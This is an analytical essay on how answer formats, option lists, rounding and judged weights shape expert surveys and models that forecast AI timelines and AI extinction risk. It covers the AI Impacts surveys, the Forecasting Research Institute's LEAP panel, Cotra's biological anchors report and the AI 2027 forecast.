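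Some critics worry that people who say 5 per cent mean something far smaller. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 per cent, but feels she should enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that many respondents gave much higher answers, and that those who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

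The first of these replies is persuasive for tiny probabilities, since the lower quartile of 1 per cent shows that many researchers are willing to write a very low number. It is less persuasive for small differences, because someone who thinks the chance is 2 or 3 per cent could well write 5.

A LessWrong post about the survey, *ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*, links to the full set of anonymised responses from 2023, so anyone can measure heaping directly by counting the individual answers. Because respondents were randomly assigned to give either percentages or dates, the data would also show whether researchers round years to 10, 20 and 50 as readily as they round percentages to 5 and 10. If they do, choosing between the two types of question partly means choosing between two kinds of rounding. In the earlier example, five points of rounding in a percentage was equivalent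 to at least ten years.

### Who answers, and what every version has in common

Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and 10 per cent in 2024. Low response rates can skew the results if people who worry about AI are more likely to answer. AI Impacts tries to limit this by paying respondents and not mentioning risk in the invitation. In the 2023 survey, about 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people gave up at the extinction questions. Among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole group. Committed activists are therefore unlikely to explain that figure.

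Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the survey but declined after reading the questions, because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his argument that simply asking researchers for a probability of human extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

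Every existing version of the question mentions extinction, so comparing them cannot show whether the word itself raises people's estimates. If it does, the estimates from all versions could be too high even if they agree closely. The replies of people who had thought little about the subject cannot show this either, since these people may be the most easily influenced by what a question suggests. AI Impacts could get closer to an answer by asking a random group to describe the worst outcome they consider realistic, and only then asking how likely it is.

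## Surveys that supply scenarios, severity levels or example odds

Karger and colleagues' finding that example odds lowered the public's estimates of extinction risk nearly a millionfold comes from research around the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with experts on catastrophic risks and with superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. It also surveyed 912 American college graduates. The median answers were:

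| Group and answer format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

For the last row, the researchers went back to people from the same sample of graduates and showed them ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimates fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI.

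The answer format and the examples changed at the same time, so the survey cannot show how much each contributed. Asking for a percentage encourages whole numbers, and 1 chance in 15 million has to be written as 0.0000067 per cent. Large numbers are easy to write in a "1 in X" blank. The examples may have had a separate effect by giving people other odds to compare with extinction. A person who thinks extinction is less likely than a particular baby becoming president has to give a number above 10 million. Researchers could separate the two effects with four groups, using each format with and without the examples.

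The graduates' estimate of AI's share of extinction risk hardly changed with the answer format. Their median for extinction caused by AI was two-fifths of their median for extinction from any cause when they were asked for percentages, and half of it when they were asked for odds. They seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers but very little sense of the absolute risk, so the format largely determined the size of their answers.

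Karger and colleagues did not give the odds version to experts or superforecasters, and no later study appears to have done so. Both groups would probably change their answers less, because many of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. But even a much smaller effect, such as a factor of 100, would lower the experts' estimate from 3 per cent to about 1 in 3,300.

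The result matters less for arrival dates, because a forecaster can express a 40 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2040 just as easily as "two in five", with plenty of room on either scale to go higher or lower.

### Three scenarios for 2030

AI experts have answered questions that supply whole scenarios. The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report its first three surveys, which drew on a panel of 339 experts. One question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

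- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours.
- With moderate progress, AI is an effective collaborator.
- With rapid progress, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops cures for cancer.

Respondents divided 100 per cent among slow, moderate and rapid progress. The experts' averages were 28 per cent for slow and 23 per cent for rapid, which leaves 49 per cent for moderate. An equal split would be about 33 per cent each. The public's average for rapid progress was 26 per cent. Across the panel's questions, superforecasters usually gave forecasts similar to the experts', and when the two groups differed, the superforecasters mostly expected less progress, so their average for rapid progress was probably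 no higher than 23 per cent.

The public was closer than the experts to an equal split on rapid progress. The public may have relied more on the list because they know less about AI, or they may simply have thought rapid progress more likely. They were further from an equal split on another question, which asked for the probabilities of six levels of AI's impact on society by 2040. The levels ranged from the impact of a leading brand of windscreen wiper to that of an event that changes the fate of the planet. The experts gave the top two levels 32 per cent, almost exactly the third that an equal split would give, while the public gave them 22 per cent. But the experts gave the bottom two levels only 16 per cent, about half of an equal share, so their match at the top may be a coincidence.

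One set of answers is not enough to work out λ, the strength of the pull towards an equal split. The experts' averages for the three scenarios fit any value from 0 to 0.69. If λ is 0.69, their evidence supports 84 per cent for moderate progress, 16 per cent for slow and 0 per cent for rapid, and rapid progress gets its 23 per cent average only because it is one of the three scenarios listed.

Averaging can also produce an equal split that nobody chose. If a third of the panel were certain of each of three scenarios, the averages would be 33 per cent each, even though every answer was 0 or 100. Survey writers also try to choose scenarios that respondents will find plausible. If they do this well, unbiased respondents may give the scenarios roughly equal probabilities.

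The list had no option for little or no progress. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. That scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI songs that listeners would rate as highly as a major record label's. Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied in a personal capacity that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Murphy added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

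Murphy is right about the instructions, but the fault-tree experiments suggest they may not be enough. Students in those experiments could see an option for "all other problems" and still gave it too small a share. Panellists who expected AI to stall had no such option and had to express that view by choosing a detailed description of something else. If the survey had listed "almost no progress" as a fourth scenario, an equal split would have given the two slowest scenarios 50 per cent together, compared with 33 per cent for "slow" alone.

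### A share of votes or a probability

Bouchard later raised the more serious problem that the original report presented the experts' answers as probabilities, when the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The report gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but 23 per cent was the experts' forecast of the share of panelists who would choose that scenario.

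Bouchard illustrated the difference with a hypothetical survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has. Bouchard argued that someone who thinks an eruption is 51 per cent likely should therefore answer 100, and someone who thinks it is 49 per cent likely should answer 0, although neither answer is the person's probability of an eruption.

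These answers are best if the penalty is proportional to the size of the error. LEAP instead bases the penalty on the square of the error, so the best answer is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In the volcano example, that average is 51 per cent for the first person, the same as her probability of an eruption.

The two numbers match only because the volcanologists all agree and are all correct. AI experts are unlikely to agree so completely about which scenario has happened. Let *p* be the probability that progress is rapid, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share that would choose "rapid" if it is not. Then:

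expected share choosing "rapid" = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

An expert might give rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, and expect 80 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. Her best answer is then 24 per cent, even though the most likely result is that only 10 per cent will choose "rapid".

The formula gives another reason not to interpret an answer near one-third as bias. Suppose the expert thinks that 30 per cent of the panel will choose roughly at random among the three scenarios and the rest will choose correctly. Her best answer is then 70 per cent of her own probability plus 30 per cent of one-third, which again comes to 24 per cent. This is the same calculation as the λ model with λ at 0.3. An unbiased expert who expects other people to be confused would therefore look as if the list had influenced her.

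The median expert took 44 minutes to complete the survey, so few respondents are likely to have worked through this. At least one superforecaster said publicly that he had misread the question. Others may have given the chance that "rapid" would win the most votes, or the share of votes they thought it was most likely to get.

Murphy defended asking about votes because the Institute can count them and reward accurate forecasts, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario happened. Murphy accepted early on that the report should have said "best matches", but at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. The Institute had changed the report by 2 December 2025, and it now says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits another critic, who writes as titotal, with persuading the Institute.

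The new wording matches the question but does not reveal which question each respondent answered. The 23 per cent probably combines forecasts of votes with direct probabilities of rapid progress, so it is not a reliable measure of either. The Institute had already excluded another question, on AI tutoring in schools, from its analysis because so many respondents misunderstood it. Most of LEAP's other questions avoid this problem because they concern measurable quantities such as electricity use.

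In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when it expected the rapid scenario, which doesn't require people to divide 100 per cent among three descriptions. But comparing the answers with those from 2025 would not isolate the effect of the format, because AI progressed in the year between the two surveys.

### Disagreement among experts and doubt within each one

For measurable quantities, LEAP asks each person for a median and for two other values, one with a 25 per cent chance that the result will be lower and one with a 25 per cent chance that it will be higher. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine all the curves into one distribution. They then divide its variance, a measure of spread, into two parts:

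total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of people's averages

The first part measures each expert's uncertainty, and the second measures how much the experts disagree. Suppose one expert's forecast for some quantity has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and another's has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. Their variances are 25 and 100, which average 62.5. The variance of their two means is 100. Of the total of 162.5, disagreement accounts for 62 per cent and individual uncertainty for 38 per cent.

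Across the LEAP questions that allowed this calculation, disagreement among experts accounted for 51 per cent of the variance and each expert's own uncertainty for 49 per cent. For the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37 per cent. The calculation excluded the scenario question because people did not give ranges for it.

One typical question asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's estimate was 18 per cent. A quarter of the experts estimated 9 per cent or less, and another quarter estimated 30 per cent or more. Experts also gave lower and upper values, and the medians of these were 9 and 28 per cent, so a typical expert's range of uncertainty was about as wide as the range covered by the middle half of the group's estimates.

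Rounding contributes very little to this spread. The combined distribution for work hours has a standard deviation of 22 points, or a variance of 484. If every expert had rounded to the nearest 10, the rounding errors would typically have a variance of about 8, less than 2 per cent of the total.

The calculation cannot detect a bias that all the experts share. If the wording of a question raised every answer by five points, the disagreement between experts and each expert's own doubt would stay the same. The work-hours question gave a baseline of 2 per cent for the share of hours that AI currently assisted, based on an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent, with a midpoint of 4.1. If experts started from 2 per cent and adjusted upwards, a baseline of 4.1 might have led all of them to give higher forecasts.

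The finding that disagreement and doubt contribute equally also depends partly on the fitted curves. Murphy and colleagues have to extend each curve beyond the lowest and highest values a person gave, and warn that the results may be less reliable there.

### Five levels of severity

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic). An equal split would give "catastrophic" 20 per cent. The survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

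If organisations and governments added no further protections against AI risks, the experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average probability of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
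| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Four of the five intervals include 20 per cent. The experts may have believed that these risks had about a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe. They clearly did not divide their points equally every time, because then all 24 averages would have been 20 per cent.

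A partial pull towards 20 per cent would still raise the lower averages. With λ at 0.24, the value implied by AI Impacts' 2023 averages, an expert whose evidence supported 7 per cent would state about 10 per cent, and one whose evidence ruled out a catastrophe would state 4.8 per cent. The experts also answered for a future with practical, cost-effective protections, and the average for every risk was still at least 5 per cent. But nobody has measured λ for these experts, and a few high answers could raise an average in the same way.

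The list of risks matters as well as the list of severity levels. Experts divided a separate 100 points for each risk, so any tendency to answer 20 per cent could recur across all 24. Some of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that a catastrophe is likely, because they did not ask for the combined probability and the risks are probably related. The study also cannot show whether experts would have given higher probabilities to 12 broader risks.

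"Catastrophic" was much broader than extinction and covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The 2023 tournament report used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, and estimates from such tournaments ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The different definitions explain at least part of the gap between these estimates and those in the table.

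The severity scale also had a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues had planned to count losses above $10 billion as catastrophic, but raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. "Severe" losses still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. An expert who expected such a loss had to choose one, and that choice could change her answer by many percentage points.

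The count of 18 risks depends on a 10 per cent cut-off, which Saeri and colleagues describe as a reference level for comparing risks rather than an objective threshold. They say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The interval for false information, for example, starts at 8.9 per cent. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless lists the 18 risks first among its findings, and adds that most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". This makes a convenient round number look like the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risks, although the estimates are too imprecise to place every risk above or below it.

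The experts also ranked the risks differently when they chose any three of the 24 as their main concerns. Overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with 20th in the severity ratings. Part of the difference may come from the format, and part from who answered. All the experts could choose any risk as a concern, but only those who knew about a risk had rated its severity.

### Testing option lists on AI experts

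No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI experts to different lists of options for the same question. AI Impacts randomly varied the wording of its questions, but everyone who divided 100 per cent among the long-run effects of HLMI saw the same five outcomes. The scenario and severity questions also had only one list of options each. Murphy wrote in November 2025 that LEAP was testing how question wording and presentation affected answers, and that the Institute would publish the results later.

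LEAP could test partition dependence by asking half its experts for the probabilities of the three scenarios and the other half only for the probabilities that progress will or will not be rapid. An equal split would give "rapid" 33 per cent in the first group and 50 per cent in the second. With λ at 0.24, the average answers would differ by 4 points. If each group had about 170 experts and their answers varied as much as they did in 2025, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 3 points, so the test could just about detect the effect. Adding a fourth scenario for one group would be a weaker test, because it would lower the equal split only from 33 to 25 per cent and change the average by about 2 points, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

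A similar test could divide "catastrophic" into two levels, such as above and below 100 million deaths. An equal split would give the two levels 33 per cent together, up from 20 per cent for the single level, and the same λ would raise their combined average by about 3 points. Few of the 24 risks had enough ratings for researchers to detect this increase in each one separately, but they could pool the results for all 24.

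## Judged probabilities inside published timeline models

Survey respondents rarely explain their percentages, but people who build timeline models usually publish their reasons and calculations. Readers can therefore replace a number chosen by judgment and see how much the forecast changes.

### The weights in the biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, set out the best-known timeline model of the early 2020s in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She wanted to know when developers would be able to train transformative AI, which she linked to a rise in world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. As *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains, she estimated how much compute the training would need with the methods of 2020. She then used forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate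 when developers could obtain that much.

Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used biology to estimate the compute needed to train one. She gave a weight to each of six hypotheses and left the remaining probability for the possibility that all six were too low.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the compute estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% |
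| Short horizon | A network somewhat larger than the brain, trained on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A system with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network as for the short horizon, trained on tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, trained on tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
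| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution estimate | 10% |

All seven weights are multiples of 5, and five of them are multiples of 10. Cotra got two of them by subtraction. She first judged that there was a 90 per cent chance that the evolution amount or less would be enough, and an 80 per cent chance for the long-horizon amount or less. She then chose weights for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses, which add up to 65. Subtracting these round numbers left round weights for the other two hypotheses, 15 for long-horizon and 10 for evolution.

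She gave the lifetime hypothesis only 5 per cent, partly because companies could already have afforded many of the training runs it implied, and none had produced transformative AI. Another reason was that machines need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the cost of training, which supported the short-horizon hypothesis. She considered the medium horizon most likely because an AI trained on tasks lasting hours or days should be much more useful than one trained on tasks lasting minutes. She also thought developers could probably find ways to avoid training on tasks lasting months.

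These reasons support the order of the weights better than their sizes. Cotra gives no reason for choosing 30 per cent for the medium horizon over 25 or 35, and she says the split depends on intuitions that differ from person to person. She also thought 25 per cent for "none of these" was defensible. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, her model gave transformative AI a 47 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Raising "none of these" to 25 per cent and reducing the other weights in proportion would lower that chance to roughly 39 per cent, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if all six hypotheses failed.

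Cotra did not split her weights equally. Seven equal shares would be 14 per cent each, and she gave the lifetime hypothesis 5 per cent. This means that λ, the strength of the pull towards equal shares, can be at most 0.35, and her weights would also fit no pull at all. One version of the model's spreadsheet sets every weight to 1, which gives each of the six hypotheses 17 per cent until the user changes something. People who start from that version may be more influenced by equal shares than Cotra was.

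A critic of the 5 per cent weight suggested instead spreading 85 per cent of the probability evenly over the tenfold increases between the largest training runs of the time, which had used about 10²³ operations, and Cotra's estimate for evolution, which was about 10⁴¹. Each tenfold increase would then get about 5 per cent, and the range around the lifetime estimate would get about 25 per cent. But an even spread would ignore Cotra's evidence against the bottom of that range.

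### A growth rate that mattered more than the weights

Cotra's weights are not the main reason her forecast now looks late to many people in the field. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the model's dates.

The larger error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which researchers reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable system. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 per cent a year. She assumed a slower gain of about 30 per cent a year for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a known image-recognition test but could not measure their progress on something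 nobody had built. Using later data, Epoch AI put the gain at about 200 per cent a year.

Cotra had warned that this adjustment left "massive room for judgment", and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate of companies' willingness to spend was fairly accurate. But most of the remaining errors led her to underestimate growth in the compute available to developers, adjusted for efficiency, which was 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

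A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose advanced AI needs a trillion times as much of this adjusted compute as the best system of 2020 used, which is 12 tenfold increases. Then:

waiting time in years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

With growth of 3.6-fold a year, the requirement is met in about 22 years, compared with about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's estimate of the requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of roughly 300,000 to shift the forecast by the same ten years.

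The retrospective can show that the growth rates were wrong, but it can't show that a date in the 2050s was wrong, because AGI has not arrived. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also helped write *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in disputes about early dates, but other people can check the growth rates.

Astral Codex Ten also notes that Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it used single values for important rates, including the rate of algorithmic progress. Using ranges instead would have put more probability on early dates and let readers see which judgement most needed checking.

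Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive version alongside her best guess. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 2 per cent in the conservative version, 18 per cent in the best guess and 45 per cent in the aggressive version. The conservative and aggressive versions changed several inputs at once, so the range does not isolate the effect of the weights. One person who replaced each value in her spreadsheet with one they thought more accurate later recalled getting a median of about 2030.

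### Cotra's revised forecast

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She had come to think that AI could transform the world once it automated most AI research, without first being able to do nearly everything a remote worker can. She also thought it more likely than before that training on short tasks would be enough. Both changes concern what kind of AI is needed and how to train it, so new measurements could inform her revision but not determine its size. She said her earlier probabilities had varied a good deal, and that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on another day or if the question had been worded differently.

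Her new forecast was 10 per cent by about 2026, 15 per cent by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. Readers worked out the yearly probabilities these figures imply:

| Period | Probability added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5 points | 1.25 points |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20 points | 3.3 points |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15 points | 3.75 points |
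| 2040 to 2050 | 10 points | 1 point |

Several readers questioned the dip before 2030. Cotra could have removed it by giving 20 per cent for 2030 instead of 15, which would make the average 2.5 points a year in each of the first three periods. Five points is a small difference for a forecast this uncertain, and someone who believed 17 or 18 per cent could have rounded to either number.

The fall after 2040 is harder to explain by rounding. Cotra defended it by arguing that companies could not keep increasing their spending so quickly, so progress would slow if that growth had not produced transformative AI by then. Another forecaster agreed but replied that nobody could be confident the slowdown would begin around 2040. Allowing for different starting dates would spread the fall over more years.

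Cotra, who now works at METR, described the software forecasts she had made in January 2026 as already "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

### Two curves in the *AI 2027* forecast

The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 depends heavily on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI can complete at a given success rate, in this case 80 per cent. One of the forecast's two methods extended the trend until AI reached the horizon needed for a "superhuman coder", which could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The main inputs were:

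| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | METR's measurements |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 | Judgement, informed by METR's 3.5 months for 2024–25 and 7 months for 2019–25 |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Nikola Jurkovic) | Judgement |
| Shape of the trend | Roughly 40% each for exponential and faster-than-exponential growth | Judgement |
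| Acceleration in the faster curve | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | Judgement |

Only the starting value came directly from data, and the forecasters treated it as exact despite METR's margin of error. Lifland later put his own weight on the faster curve at 45 per cent. Like Halstead's equal weights on four limits, these nearly equal weights may reflect considered judgement or a pull towards an equal split.

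If the first doubling takes *T* months, *n* doublings take *nT* months on the exponential curve. On the faster curve they take:

10*T*(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This total can never exceed 10*T*, or 45 months when *T* is 4.5. After 45 months the faster curve reaches an infinite time horizon, whatever the starting horizon was. Counting 2,000 working hours in a year, and leaving out any speed-up from AI helping with AI research, the two curves give these waits:

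| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This difference adds 28 months to the wait on the exponential curve, but only 8 on the faster curve. The wait also depends heavily on the choice of 10 per cent for the acceleration. With Lifland's required horizon, the wait is 51 months if the acceleration is 5 per cent and 28 months if it is 15 per cent.

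### What a mixture weight does

Suppose one curve gives a 60 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by 2028 and another gives 10 per cent. If *w* is the weight on the faster curve, the combined forecast is:

*w* × 60% + (1 − *w*) × 10%

| Weight on the faster curve | Combined probability by 2028 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 70% | 45% |

The curves are 50 points apart, so shifting ten points of weight from one to the other moves the forecast by five points. If the slower curve gave 50 per cent instead of 10, the same shift would move the forecast by only one point. People who disagree about a weight should therefore first check how far apart the curves are on the date they care about.

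The method of averaging also affects the result. Epoch AI has combined rival forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds. With equal weights, the odds here, 60 to 40 and 10 to 90, give a probability of 29 per cent by this method, compared with 35 per cent when the probabilities are averaged directly.

Evidence can change the weights by calculation. If a new measurement is three times as likely under the faster curve as under the slower one, a weight of 40 per cent on the faster curve becomes:

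(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

Cotra made a rough adjustment of this kind when she lowered the weight on the lifetime hypothesis. She ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already used without success and reduced the probability of amounts slightly above them, which removed about 30 per cent of the hypothesis's probability. When she set the weight, she described the evidence as almost a factor of two against the hypothesis, which is a larger reduction. Because the weight is as low as 5 per cent, the discrepancy changes it by only a percentage point or two.

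Some critics would avoid mixtures altogether. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* recommends a single framework that covers both training one network and searching through possible designs, which roughly correspond to growing up and evolution in nature. A reply on the same page defends Cotra's approach by interpreting each weight as the chance that the first transformative AI will resemble that hypothesis. Roodman's framework would remove the need to weight rival hypotheses, but someone would still have to estimate how large the search through designs must be.

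### titotal's critique and the reply

The computational physicist titotal reviewed the *AI 2027* calculations in 2025 and objected most strongly to the faster curve. Lifland and his colleagues had argued that people need less extra skill to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for AI, because far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for year-long projects. METR's data did show faster growth in 2024 and 2025, but many other curves also speed up, so the data only weakly supported one in which each doubling takes exactly 10 per cent less time than the last.

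Another user changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most common arrival date was still in 2026, and its median was 2035. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds can do nothing useful, so much of the forecast evidently came from the assumed shape of growth.

titotal also found a judgement hidden behind a curve fitted to data. The forecast's other method estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and the published explanation included a fitted curve. The simulations used dates that the forecasters had adjusted for other reasons.

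Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, paid titotal a $500 reward and withdrew an argument for the faster curve that implied slower growth. He agreed that the exact form of the curve was "fairly arbitrary", though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He still thought growth would eventually speed up, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. This is a reason to expect acceleration at very long horizons, but it gives little indication of when that acceleration would begin, and the forecast is most sensitive to acceleration in the next few years.

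Lifland also explained how much the forecast depended on the weight. His updated model gave about a 25 to 40 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He said that someone very confident that growth had no built-in acceleration would get a significantly lower probability, though still above 10 per cent. His median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, after corrections to the model.

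The two sides disagreed more fundamentally about whether to model factors with little data. Lifland wanted to include every factor he considered important and let forecasters adjust the inputs by judgement. He called the result the "least bad" timelines model available, and argued that publishing it let people such as titotal find its mistakes. titotal thought a complicated model could give weakly supported guesses more authority than they deserved.

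The blogger dynomight asked how much the mathematics adds to drawing a curve by hand. A commenter in the discussion of titotal's critique argued that a forecaster might as well draw the graph herself if she chooses the inputs that feel right and small changes to them greatly change the answer. Lifland agreed that having so many free choices was a reason to distrust the forecast.

Mathematics can show what a set of guesses implies, but it cannot make the guesses more accurate. A hand-drawn curve would have made the forecasters' judgement more obvious, but it would also have been harder to criticise. It was only because the forecasters had specified the faster curve exactly that titotal could show it becomes infinite after 45 months. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his own forecast later, to 2028, in significant part because of the model.

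### The AI Futures Model in 2026

The AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. According to the project, the model's original version used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Some of the inputs were new data, including a revised set of METR tasks and results for three recent models. Both forecasters also lowered their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. These estimates combine the new data with judgement about which part of the trend will continue.

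Kokotajlo made one further change that was mostly judgement. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80 per cent time horizon of three years, and he cut this to one year because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. AI Futures Project does not report how much each change contributed, but a simplified calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose today's 80 per cent horizon is one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant:

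| Horizon required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 69 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 60 months | 44 months |

Faster doubling alone shortens the wait by 19 months, and the lower requirement alone shortens it by 9. Together they shorten it by 25 months rather than 28, because each doubling that is no longer needed saves less time when doublings are quick. The actual model gives much earlier dates because it includes AI speeding up AI research, so only the relative sizes of these reductions are informative.

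Lifland's median moved by at least as much as Kokotajlo's, although the update mentions no change to Lifland's required horizon. This also suggests that the doubling time and the new data caused most of the shift. The comparison is imperfect because the two forecasters use different values for other inputs and Lifland started from a later date.

Claude Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast in two ways. Its measured time horizon was part of the data that supported faster doubling, and he lowered the requirement because the model impressed him overall. Making both changes is reasonable if he saw abilities in everyday use that METR's tasks do not measure. If he was reacting to the same coding ability METR had measured, he counted some of the evidence twice. The published explanation is too short to show which was the case.

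Judged inputs can also change when a forecaster re-examines them. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After rechecking his numbers, he found he was close to Lifland on the Automated Coder and expected AI to match top experts later than he had said. He said his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### Models that multiply steps

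Other forecasters divide a development into steps that must all happen and multiply their probabilities. Small differences at each step can then produce a large difference in the result:

| Probability of each step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 85% | 44% | 20% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |

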